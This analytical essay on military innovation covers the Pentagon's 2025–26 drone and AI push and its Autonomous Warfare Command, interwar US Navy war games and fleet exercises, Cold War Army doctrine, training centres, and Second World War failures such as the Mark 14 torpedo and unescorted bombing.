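American civilian leaders are now trying again with drones and AI. In July 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo called *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. It let colonels buy small drones for their units and set a goal of giving every squad attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth also created one direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems that summer.

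The largest step came on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It is meant to speed up the use of drones and robots across all the services, and would have some powers that normally belong to a service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth cited Ukraine's ability to adapt as the model. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command's launch. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL of senior enlisted rank. This fits Posen's account, in which a politician who sees a threat goes around the admirals and generals for help.

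The services began some of this themselves. The Navy created a robotics speciality for sailors in February 2024, well before Hegseth took office, according to Correll (2024), in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that the order for a new Army command came on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech. The Army may agree with him or, as Gallo's argument suggests, want to stay ahead of him. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up a component of the joint command.

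Hegseth seems to have taken Rosen's point about careers. In his September speech he said the services needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters" and announced new job categories in each military department. So far the new jobs are few and mostly junior. The first ten robotics technician integrators graduated in October 2026 from a Special Forces pilot programme that the rest of the Army is watching (Lawrence 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Around the same time, hundreds of soldiers moved into a new space operations field (Slayton 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*), so the Army can fill a new speciality quickly when it wants to.

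The specialists' rank matters more than their number. The ten technicians are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and lieutenants and do not normally become generals. Their job is to advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The Navy's new speciality is for enlisted sailors. In December 2025, the Army created an AI speciality for officers, 49B, and invited officers from other branches to transfer into it. But officers in such technical fields usually advise commanders and seldom lead combat units. The arrangement resembles the Navy's old engineering corps, whose members could not command ships.

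Army aviation has shown how a branch built around helicopters can neglect drones. The generals who championed helicopters in the 1950s were so successful that aviation became a separate branch, led by pilots, in 1983. According to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that branch spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to pair its helicopters with the Shadow, a limited drone. Pilots with years of flight training led the helicopter platoons, while enlisted soldiers operated the drones, and the drone platoons were a low priority for talent and money. The promotion pathway created for helicopter pilots had become an obstacle to adopting drones, a problem to which Rosen gives little attention in his theory.

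There is little evidence yet on whether the services will keep and promote their AI specialists. In June 2025, Sweeney (2025) was still asking readers of *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* to imagine an Air Force career field for AI engineers. Sweeney wants engineers to serve inside fighter squadrons and other ordinary units, and a senior AI leader to stay in post for six to ten years, which is long by military standards but shorter than Moffett's twelve. Sweeney also treats keeping such people as an unsolved problem.

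Adopting AI is complicated in a way that adopting helicopters was not, because most of the expertise is in private companies. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that a government loses some of that expertise whenever it tightens its control over the companies. The Army has tried to bring the experts inside by giving technology executives direct commissions in its reserve through Detachment 201, an example cited in Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025). Moffett taught senior officers the new technology, while Detachment 201 gives rank to people who already know it. But part-time reservists are unlikely to command brigades or sit on many promotion boards, so they can't do for AI what Moffett's captains did for aircraft.

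For now the drone campaign fits Posen's account better. Within about eighteen months, civilian orders have changed what the services buy and how they are organised, far faster than a new generation of officers could have. But Kennedy also got manuals, courses and extra men fairly quickly, and those proved easy to reverse. The new specialists are still marginal in their services, and the oldest of their specialities is less than three years old.

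A single joint command may also weaken competition between the services. If Sapolsky and Cote are right, each service should work harder on drones when it fears that another will take the mission. Hegseth wants to bring scattered efforts together, which should reduce waste but could also let the services leave drones to the joint command. The service components might preserve some competition if funding depends on results.

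The Pentagon has set a tight timetable for its Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November told Project Agincourt to direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the year and choose a commander by 7 January. The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, less than sixteen months before President Trump's term ends. Congress could give it a permanent budget and a say in promotions, as it did for special operations. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. That would be quicker, but the next defence secretary could take them back.

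## Exercises and other countries' wars as substitutes for combat

A service that isn't fighting can stage battles against itself. It can also study other countries' wars, which is known as vicarious learning. The best-known staged battles are those the US Navy held between the world wars, partly because the Navy later fought the enemy it had rehearsed against, so historians can compare the rehearsals with the war.

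### Games at Newport

According to the Hoover Institution, war games took up much of the 11-month course for officers that the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, ran every year from 1919 to 1941. The course ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a war with Japan. Students moved model ships across a marked floor or plotted fleets on charts, knowing only what their own scouts had reported, while umpires worked out the damage from tables. An officer who had spent years in destroyers learned how the different parts of a fleet worked together.

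In war games at the Naval War College, players could use ships the U.S. Navy had not built and lose ships it could not risk in an exercise. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2018) argues that the college was the Navy's main think tank for much of the interwar period, and that its games tested strategies, ship types and uses of aircraft in ways that full-scale exercises could not. The college's influence declined after 1933, but Friedman argues that the Navy had by then made most of its important decisions about aviation and the plan against Japan.

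Early versions of that plan sent the fleet straight across the Pacific, an idea known as the "through ticket". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) credits the games with steering the Navy away from it. The Diplomat's *Wargames Losing Is Learning Learning Is Winning* (2020) highlights a 1933 game whose heavy losses made planners think again about Japan and how to defeat it. This lesson didn't depend on the umpires' loss tables, which could easily have been wrong, because a fleet that reaches the western Pacific with damaged ships and no repair base is in trouble under almost any table.

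Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, said afterwards that the Newport war games had covered everything except the kamikaze attacks (quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *#Wargame History*, 2019). His praise is probably too generous, since he was a Newport graduate and the games of the 1930s seem to have neglected operating many carriers together.

Japan's navy also played war games. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese officers between the wars used the results as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured.

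### The raid on the Panama Canal

The Navy also held 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Albert Nofi's history of the exercises notes that the Navy had few demanding overseas duties in those years and spent most of its time training. Most major warships could therefore take part.

Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first to use the large new carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Blue, with *Lexington*, had to defend the Panama Canal, and Black, with *Saratoga*, had to disable it. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves proposed sending *Saratoga* on a fast, roundabout approach with a single cruiser, partly because the Navy couldn't afford the fuel to send the destroyers that way too, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*. Before dawn on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal, Reeves began launching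 70 aircraft (45 according to Time's *Canal Destroyed*). The attack surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that it had destroyed two sets of locks.

Blue battleships then found the *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and a submarine "sank" her again soon afterwards, but the umpires let her continue. Black battleships had caught the *Lexington* the day before, and the umpires had ruled her heavily damaged and cut her speed to 18 knots when they should have ruled her sunk. One cruiser changed sides during the exercise to replace an escort that was short of fuel, and broke the rules by continuing to report to its old side.

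The umpires sensibly revived the carriers because the Navy had brought thousands of men to Panama, and removing a carrier early would have wasted days of training. Reviving a sunk ship does little harm if the evaluators remember that it was sunk, as they did here. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about the danger to the carriers. Admiral William Pratt, who had led the Black force, thought that disabling the canal was worth losing a carrier.

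Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, argues that official reports stressed operational faults and missed the raid's strategic meaning because officers still saw naval war as a contest between battleships. But the raid made a profound impression on tacticians, according to a history in Naval Aviation News, and Pratt became the Navy's most senior officer the following year. The exercise had shown that a carrier could deliver a surprise attack but might not survive it, so Wiley's caution was a fair reading of the evidence.

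### The raid on Pearl Harbor

In 1932 Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell led a similar raid on Hawaii. Jones and many other writers assign it to Fleet Problem XIII, but Yarnell's own report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), places it in a joint exercise with the Army. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum also dates the fleet problem to March and April, after the raid.

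Blue had to recapture Oahu from a Black garrison. Early on Sunday 7 February, in rough seas and a 35-knot wind, the *Saratoga* and *Lexington* launched about 150 aircraft from 40 miles offshore. The pilots attacked airfields and an army barracks, met little opposition and all returned. American Heritage's *Early Warning*, a popular account, says they also attacked ships in the harbour, but Yarnell's detailed list of targets includes none.

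The umpires ruled that Blue had lost 26 aircraft and that a submarine had damaged the *Saratoga* while she was recovering planes. Over the next few days the defenders wore the attackers down. By the evening of 10 February the umpires had ruled that Blue had only 52 aircraft left and that the *Saratoga*'s flight deck was out of action. After the landings on 12 February they counted 23 undamaged aircraft. American Heritage quotes their conclusion that carriers could probably not attack a well-defended Oahu without risking serious damage.

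Yarnell disagreed with many of the rulings, which he thought rested on poor information and artificial rules. He wrote in his report that an exercise can demonstrate time, movement and the endurance of people and machines, but not damage. The raid proved that two carriers could cross from California, launch in bad weather before sunrise and put their aircraft over Oahu soon after dawn. The number of planes the defenders would have shot down remained a matter of opinion. Yarnell's own estimates were also opinions, and he had an interest in making carriers look good.

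The exercise was more useful because the garrison was free to deceive its attackers. At one airfield, pilots machine-gunned eleven bombers that turned out to be dummies, and others dropped 45 large bombs on an ammunition store that the defenders had already emptied. Yarnell concluded that a land-based air force is extremely difficult to destroy if it scatters and hides its planes.

Yarnell did not warn of a Japanese carrier attack in his report, although in the popular story conservative admirals ignored such a warning. The umpires did play down his raid, but Yarnell himself thought an enemy would more likely put aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range, because no nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences. Nine years later Japan attacked with six carriers. Yarnell had shown that such a raid was possible, but his judgement of whether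 anyone would try it depended on a forecast of how many carriers nations would build, which no exercise could test.

The landing exercise that followed had less dramatic results, but the services seem to have made more use of them. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, 640 soldiers stood in for an invasion force of 40,000, while horses and mules swam ashore. Landing the guns, wagons and animals took more than seven and a half hours. Major General Malin Craig, who led the Blue troops and later became the Army's chief of staff, concluded that landings needed control of the air and guns that could drive themselves off the boats. Emile Moses, a Marine officer in the exercise, later had a civilian swamp tractor redesigned as the tracked landing vehicle that Marines used in the Pacific. The officers learned these things from physical facts they could measure instead of estimate,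 such as how long it takes to get a gun up a beach.

### The US Army and the 1973 war

According to Gallo, the US Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, only once in wartime. Two of the five changes altered principles more than practice. Still, that is more peacetime change than Posen's theory would predict. One reason for it is that the Army could study other countries' wars.

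The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, and the US Army was turning back to defending Western Europe, where it expected to face far larger Soviet armoured forces. That October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and in less than three weeks the Arab and Israeli armies lost more tanks than the US Army kept in Europe. Egyptian infantry with Soviet guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks that attacked without infantry or artillery support. General William DePuy, head of the Army's new Training and Doctrine Command, sent officers to Israel within a few months to study the battlefields.

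The US Army's 1976 manual, which set out the doctrine of Active Defense, drew heavily on the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. It taught that weapons had become far deadlier, that the Army had to win the first battle because it would have no time to recover from losing it, and that an outnumbered defender should move its forces sideways to meet the enemy's main attack. General William DePuy, who oversaw the manual, had wanted to turn the Army back towards Europe before the war began, so the war gave him evidence for a policy he already favored and made it more urgent.

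Critics soon objected that the manual was too defensive and prepared the Army for only the first wave of a Soviet attack. General Donn Starry, who had helped write it, came to a similar view while commanding a corps in Germany. He thought his corps might stop the leading Soviet divisions and then be overwhelmed by those behind them. In 1977 Starry revisited the Golan Heights, where outnumbered Israeli tank crews had held off the Syrians, and then took over DePuy's old command. The 1982 manual introduced AirLand Battle, in which the Army would try to seize the initiative and attack the enemy's follow-on forces far behind the front while fighting the leading ones.

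Officers used the same three weeks of fighting to support both manuals. DePuy's team looked mainly at what modern weapons did to tanks, while Starry also asked how an outnumbered army had won. Another country's war involves real casualties and a real enemy, but observers choose which questions to ask about it and can't rerun it with their own army. Posen remarks in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the "air" part of AirLand Battle still looked underdeveloped in the Gulf War of 1991. US officers could not learn from Israel's experience how the US Army and the US Air Force would support each other.

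### The National Training Center

The most striking evidence for realistic training comes from American fighter pilots in the Vietnam War. Until 1968, Navy pilots over North Vietnam shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for each one they lost. The Navy then set up its Topgun school, where crews fought instructors who flew like the enemy. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to 1. The Air Force had no equivalent school until 1975, and its ratio stayed at around 2 to 1. Few experiments on military training come this close to having a control group, although the two services flew different missions and used different missiles, and the number of combats was small.

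Major General Paul Gorman, who ran training under DePuy, wanted the same thing for ground troops. In the early 1980s the Army opened the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Visiting battalions spent about two weeks in the field fighting a resident opposing force that used Soviet tactics and knew the ground well. Soldiers and vehicles carried lasers and sensors that registered hits, so umpires no longer had to guess who had shot whom. Instruments tracked the vehicles' positions and recorded radio traffic, and observers followed each unit throughout.

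The opposing force usually won. After each battle the observers led an after-action review, in which officers and soldiers discussed what they had planned, what had happened and why. The recordings made it hard for a commander to blame bad luck, and a lieutenant could point out a colonel's mistake in front of others. Posen describes a habit of settling problems in private, and the reviews worked against it.

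The centre also produced enough battles to study statistically. RAND researchers found that attacks rarely succeeded when a unit had scouted the enemy badly, and Army researchers found that battalions that had driven their tanks more miles in training at home tended to do better at Fort Irwin. Good commanders may explain part of the second result, since they both train their units more and fight better. Even so, the Army could now compare dozens of battles, whereas the Fleet Problems had given the Navy one large battle a year to argue about.

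Exercises at Fort Irwin measured how well a unit performed a task the Army already valued, so in the terms used earlier they served reform better than innovation. The lasers represented artillery poorly and couldn't reproduce fear. Units fought a Soviet-style force in a desert, which suited the 1991 war with Iraq. Many American soldiers said afterwards that the opposing force had been tougher than the Iraqis. But the exercises didn't help the Army ask whether it was preparing for the wrong kind of war, and hardly anyone at Fort Irwin practised counterinsurgency in the 1980s.

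### China's "peace disease"

China's People's Liberation Army has not fought a major war since it invaded northern Vietnam for about a month in 1979. Its newspapers complain of "peace disease", meaning the habits of an army that doesn't expect to fight, such as drills staged for show and inflated training reports. An official slogan, the "five incapables", refers to some officers' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. This self-criticism is useful evidence of these problems, but Chinese leaders also use it to demand discipline and loyalty, so it doesn't show how bad the problems are.

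The Chinese army has copied some of the American remedy. At Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia, a permanent opposing force fights visiting brigades. In 2014 it beat six of the seven brigades it fought. State media reported the results, which suggests that the army was interested in more than looking good.

M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019) traces China's military strategy since 1949, and most of its evidence on change comes from periods when China was at peace. Fravel counts nine strategic guidelines and considers three of them (1956, 1980 and 1993) major changes in how China planned to fight. Each followed a significant shift in how other countries were fighting or preparing to fight. The 1973 Arab-Israeli War prompted the 1980 change, and the Gulf War the 1993 one. Fravel also finds that such shifts led to major change only when the Communist Party's leaders were united.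 Senior officers recognized the importance of the 1973 war by the mid-1970s, but the divisions of the Cultural Revolution delayed their response.

China's military change in 1993 fits Posen's theory poorly. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and China faced less danger of invasion than it had for decades. Senior officers led the change, and the party let them. This is closer to Rosen's account, although the officers were responding more to a foreign war than to a lasting change in China's own position. But three cases are not many, and China's generals are party members, so it is harder there than in the United States to separate the military from the politicians.

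### Ukraine

Armies around the world have been learning from Russia's invasion of Ukraine since 2022. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Chinese officers had visited the Russian side of the front to draw tactical lessons. Chinese military writers have paid particular attention to cheap drones, the Starlink satellites that keep Ukrainian units connected, and the ammunition and industry that a long war demands. Western armies have drawn similar lessons about drones and ammunition, and many are rebuilding air defences they had neglected since the Cold War.

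It is less clear how far the lessons from Ukraine apply to other wars. Neither side there has controlled the air, which helps explain the trenches and the dependence on drones. American officers can reasonably ask whether a war would look the same if their air force controlled the sky, though officers who don't want to change can also use that argument. An invasion of Taiwan would have to cross at least 80 miles of sea, so the most relevant part of the war for China may be the fighting in the Black Sea, where Ukraine used missiles and unmanned boats to push back a much larger fleet.

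Exercises can help test which lessons from other countries' wars transfer. In May 2025 about ten Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy in a NATO exercise in Estonia, which showed NATO troops how their own units coped with methods from a real war. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Ukrainians "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in about half a day. The opposing force at Fort Irwin now also uses drones, and searches for visiting brigades by their radio signals. Such exercises reveal weaknesses better than they test solutions, because each side in Ukraine changes its drones and jamming every few months and an opposing force can quickly fall behind.

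### What makes an exercise informative

Posen doubts that peacetime simulation proves much. He suspects that an honest comparison of expectations before the 1999 Kosovo war with what happened would show how much armed forces still couldn't know. Rosen, in *Winning the Next War*, thinks simulation helps officers imagine a new kind of war and work out what it would demand of them, even though it can't predict who would win.

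The Navy's record is consistent with both views. Newport's games gave Reeves ideas he later tested on the *Langley*. But officers' estimates of plane and carrier losses in 1929 and 1932 depended on the umpires. Posen's doubt therefore applies much more to predicting damage and victory than to discovering problems.

An exercise is more likely to reveal such problems if the opponent is free to try to win. In the Pentagon's large Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He used motorcycle couriers to avoid electronic eavesdropping and "sank" 16 American ships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the fleet, as the umpires had done in 1929, but then restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up his command in protest. CIMSEC's *The Navy’s New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure*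 describes an article in which Admiral Scott Swift of the Pacific Fleet revealed that until the mid-2010s American ships weren't practising realistic, unscripted fights against other ships. This gap is serious because navies have no real case to study, as great powers have never fought a fleet battle with modern precision weapons, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *How the fleet forgot to fight*.

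Outcomes also need to be measured in ways that the people being tested can't dispute, so a laser hit or a stopwatch time is better than an umpire's ruling. Where measurement is impossible, evaluators can follow Yarnell and record what happened separately from what they estimate would have happened.

Finally, the results need to have consequences for the people in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that today's Pentagon games seldom influence doctrine and often reinforce comfortable assumptions. But consequences can also corrupt the exercise. If commanders who lose are passed over for promotion, they will rehearse for the test and hide their mistakes in the review. Officially, the Army used Fort Irwin to train units, not to grade their commanders, but many commanders believed a bad rotation would hurt them anyway. It is safer to attach the consequences to plans and budgets,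 so that a general whose plan fails has to change it or explain in writing why not. A loss can then help a commander, as long as the same plan doesn't lose again the following year.

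## When peacetime preparation was wrong, and how well war corrected it

A service can run honest exercises for twenty years and still prepare badly for war. Posen and Rosen mostly ask whether armed forces change in peacetime, which leaves open whether the changes are good and whether war corrects mistakes faster than peace does. The United States is a useful case because its forces entered the Second World War with several serious mistakes in their preparation and had time to correct them.

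### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo in 1941. The Navy had begun developing it in 1922, when admirals expected submarines to help the fleet sink battleships. Many battleships had an outer hull that absorbed the blast of a torpedo hitting the side. The designers therefore added a secret exploder, the Mark 6, to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where the blast could break it.

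Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy had few to spare. Matthews (2011) reports in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* that the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, approved the design after two live shots, one of which failed. According to Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, the Navy then fired no production torpedo at a real target before the war. Its tests used a dummy warhead, with an upward-facing camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. A torpedo running much too deep also passes under the ship, so the tests could not reveal this fault, which was the first that crews discovered in combat.

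The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, proved this by having a crew fire at moored fishing nets. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau of Ordnance told Lockwood he had done the test wrong, but accepted his finding on 1 August.

When torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded too early. The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and in some waters it triggered the sensor. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and seven that would have hit blew up short of their targets. In June, Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, got permission to switch off the magnetic exploders.

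Crews then found that the ordinary contact exploder was faulty too. A square hit could crush its weak firing mechanism, so the best shots were the most likely to fail. In July the *Tinosa* crippled a tanker, then fired one torpedo after another into it without an explosion. Lockwood's staff found the cause by firing torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropping dummy warheads from a crane. By October 1943 submarines were carrying torpedoes that worked.

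Matthews writes that the whole repair took 21 months from Pearl Harbor, and points out that the Navy could have done the crane test cheaply years earlier. Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, wrote in early 1944 that much of the work "could, and should, have been accomplished years ago".

Combat showed immediately that torpedoes were missing their targets, but not why. The bureau blamed the crews, and the expert it sent to Pearl Harbor in January 1942 attributed all the trouble to them. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the magnetic exploder as a young officer, kept his submarines using it until the head of the Navy, Admiral Ernest King, ordered him to stop. The German and British navies had already abandoned their own magnetic exploders, but Hoffman, in *America Adapting*, thinks Lockwood didn't know this, so the Navy missed a chance to learn from their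 combat experience.

### Cautious captains

The bureau's explanation was believable because training had made some captains too cautious. In the prewar exercises, aircraft seemed to find submarines easily, so the submarine force taught its crews to stay deep, hide and attack by sound. Only five of Newport's 136 war games gave submarines a significant part, so the games did little to challenge this approach. The submarine command concluded in its postwar history that sound attacks from deep water had been of negligible importance. Crews had not practised attacking on the surface at night, which German submarines were already doing with great success.

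Captains who followed their training soon found that their superiors no longer agreed with it. On one of the first patrols, the *Gudgeon* followed its instructions by moving slowly underwater during the day and not pressing night attacks. The fleet staff criticised it for both.

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen treats the replacement of captains as the main way the submarine force learned. A submarine on patrol was alone, so the easiest way for the Navy to change how it fought was to change its captain. The younger captains were disproportionately successful. The historian Clay Blair estimated that the Navy removed about 40 of its 135 Pacific submarine captains in 1942, almost 30 percent. Junge, in *The First Skipper Problem*, found 29 removals among 131 captains in the records, or 22 percent. Only 14 of these were for poor patrols, and ten were for physical or mental illness. Five of the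 14 later commanded submarines again.

The true share is therefore probably closer to a fifth than a third, and the share removed for lack of aggression was about a tenth. Junge doubts that the removals improved the odds much, and the annual results from Hoffman don't settle whether they did.

| Year | Patrols | Ships sunk | Tons sunk | Ships per patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 350 | 180 | 725,000 | 0.5 |
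| 1943 | about 350 | 335 | 1.5 million | 1.0 |
| 1944 | 520 | over 600 | nearly 3 million | 1.2 |

Sinkings per patrol nearly doubled in 1943, although fully working torpedoes arrived only in the last months of that year. This suggests that better captains and tactics helped, but so did radar, better intelligence, and earlier torpedo repairs.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a new captain from that of better torpedoes on individual boats. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, Donald McGregor of the *Seahorse* refused in 1943 to attack ships whose escorts might have sonar, and ordered his second-in-command, Slade Cutter, to stay in his cabin for objecting. Cutter took over the boat in October 1943, just as the good torpedoes became available, and sank 19 ships, one of the best records of the war.

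### Bombers without escorts

The US Army Air Forces entered the war with a doctrine of unescorted daylight bombing because, according to Lesher's *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II*, planners believed the B-17 bomber was invincible. Each B-17 carried many machine guns, and a tight formation could fire in every direction. By 1940 the British and German air forces had both learned that bombers without fighter escort suffered heavy losses in daylight. American planners could reply, with some justification, that the B-17 flew higher and was better armed.

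On 14 October 1943, 291 bombers set out to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in southern Germany. Their escorts turned back at the German border for lack of fuel. *Black Thursday*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, records that the Germans shot down 60 bombers, with about 600 men aboard. Another 17 crashed in England or were fit only for scrap, and 121 needed repairs.

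A crew had to complete 25 missions before it could go home. If the Germans shot down 5 percent of the bombers on every mission, about 28 percent of crews would finish. The loss rate on that October raid was nearly 21 percent, and at that rate about one crew in 300 would finish. The Air Forces stopped sending bombers beyond the range of their fighters, and resumed deep raids in strength early in 1944, when P-51 Mustangs with extra fuel tanks could go with them.

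The first warning had come in August, when the Americans also lost 60 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, according to the National WWII Museum's *“Black Thursday” October 14, 1943*. Commanders explained those losses away by pointing to the damage on the ground and the number of German fighters their gunners claimed to have shot down. These claims were far too high, partly because several gunners often fired at the same aircraft and each reported a kill.

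Pfeffer denies that ignorance or hubris explains the lack of escort fighters. Engineers in the 1930s had good reason to doubt that a fighter could carry enough fuel to reach Germany and still outfly lighter German fighters. This is a fair defence of the planners' not having an escort, but a weaker defence of their confidence that bombers could do without one.

Rosen does not count the escort fighter as a success of wartime learning either. He writes in *Winning the Next War* that General Henry Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, "got lucky". He thinks desperation had more to do with it than analysis, and that the Germans helped by moving their fighters in a way that made the new escorts more useful.

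### Carriers, 1942–44

Carrier aviation is a better test of what militaries can learn from war, because the Navy's preparation for it was good but incomplete. Jones argues that carriers became decisive only after the failures of 1942 and the reorganisation of 1943–44. As late as 1939, Admiral King, a qualified pilot, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes.

The battles of 1942 showed how much the Navy still had to work out. Even at Midway, which it won, its dive-bomber squadrons were poorly coordinated. Off Guadalcanal that autumn, carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, and shipboard controllers often failed to get fighters to the right place. By the end of October the Japanese had sunk the *Wasp* and the *Hornet* and badly damaged the *Enterprise*, whose captain, Osborne Hardison, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

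The doctrine took about another year. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted rules for keeping several carriers in one tight formation, with a common timetable for launching and landing. In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a manual, PAC-10, that let any carrier join any group without learning new procedures. By early 1944 Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher's Task Force 58 was attacking Japanese bases with several carrier groups at once, while officers in each ship's combat information centre combined radar and radio reports to direct the fighters. Jones emphasises how improvised the process was. King's staff didn't publish its analysis of the autumn battles until March 1943, and much of the early reform came from individual admirals writing memos.

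War probably could not have produced the rest of Task Force 58 in the same two years. In 1940 the Navy had ordered the *Essex*, the first of the large carriers that made up much of the force, and she joined the fleet on the last day of 1942. In the meantime, the seven carriers in service when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor held off the Japanese, and their pilots trained many of the next generation. Mitscher had been a naval aviator since 1916, and Sherman had learned to fly in his late forties, as Moffett had encouraged older officers to do. But several admirals who pushed for the reforms, including Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, were not aviators, so the promotion pathway explains only part of the result.

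Japan had the same kind of combat to learn from. It started the war with more experienced carrier pilots and, in Jones's judgement, better aircraft. But it trained pilots slowly and in small numbers, and could not replace those it lost in 1942 with men of equal skill, which made the lessons of combat much less useful to it.

Militaries could also learn the wrong lesson from war. At Midway the Japanese shot down nearly all the American torpedo bombers, which scored no hits, while the dive bombers sank the carriers. The Navy responded by carrying more dive bombers and fewer torpedo bombers. Cox thinks this was a mistake, because Japanese battleships and heavy cruisers were almost impossible to sink with bombs alone. The problem was the torpedo. Pilots had orders to drop it low and slow to protect its machinery, and tests after Midway showed that such drops made it hit the water flat and break.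 By mid-1944 the Navy had a much better torpedo but fewer aircraft to drop it, which Cox gives as one reason aircraft sank disappointingly few ships in the Battle of the Philippine Sea.

Murray argues that forces which take evidence seriously in peacetime adapt faster in war, and that most others give up their prewar ideas only after great losses. The US Navy's record partly supports this, but attention to evidence varied widely within the service. The officers who ran the Fleet Problems openly criticised each other's performance, while the Bureau of Ordnance hardly tested its torpedoes. The surface fleet had cut back realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in the dark in 1923. In 1942 it lost many ships to the Japanese in night battles around Guadalcanal, and American destroyers did not carry out a successful surprise torpedo attack at night until August 1943. Brent Powers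 contrasts these battles with the submarine campaign, in which the Navy identified and corrected the causes of its early failure.

### Innovation that does harm

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues that change can also make a service worse. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, traces harmful innovation to growing commitments and shrinking resources. A service's leaders can't meet their new tasks by the old methods, so they gamble on a radically new capability. They pay for it by stripping older capabilities before they know whether the new one works. In war the new capability can't do the job alone, the enemy exploits the gaps, and the troops have to relearn the methods their service had discarded.

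His main example is British armour. Britain and Germany both developed new kinds of armoured warfare between the wars, so a theory based only on whether an army innovated would rate them about equally. Germany had mixed panzer divisions. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo 2021) describes how the British instead formed armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from other arms. In North Africa in 1941–42, the Germans repeatedly drew British tanks onto concealed anti-tank guns, which infantry and artillery could have dealt with.

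Kuo also compares the US Navy and Air Force, which both prepared for strategic air warfare after 1945 but then had to fight a very different war in Korea. Another comparison covers the US Army's two reorganisations of its divisions between 1952 and 1965. The first produced the "pentomic" division, designed for nuclear battlefields, which the Army abandoned after a few years without ever using it in war.

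Kuo's theory is useful because a government can observe both of its warning signs, a growing task and scarce money, in peacetime. *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, in War on the Rocks, similarly argues that when money is scarce, investing in one mission means neglecting another. The Marine Corps's Force Design shows both signs, but that doesn't prove it is a mistake. The Marines also faced both in the early 1930s, and the landing doctrine they produced was one of the great successes of the war. However, they cut few existing capabilities to develop it, and whether a military makes such cuts may be the more important half of Kuo's argument.

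### Learning what to measure

Rosen agrees that services can innovate in war but thinks they do it slowly and often too late to matter. *Winning the Next War* attributes this to the fog of war and the urgency of combat. Before an army can learn from results, its leaders have to decide what counts as success, which Rosen calls a strategic measure of effectiveness, and then find a way to collect that information. Ground gained, prisoners, casualties and wrecked equipment are all possible measures, and they often conflict.

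Rosen's example is the British tank, which first fought on the Somme in September 1916. Early tanks were slow and broke down constantly, so they would have disappointed a general who hoped to break through the German lines. British commanders gradually came to see the war as one of attrition, in which the aim was to use up Germany's manpower faster than their own. To judge the tank by that standard, they needed to know how many men the Germans were losing, and their estimates were poor.

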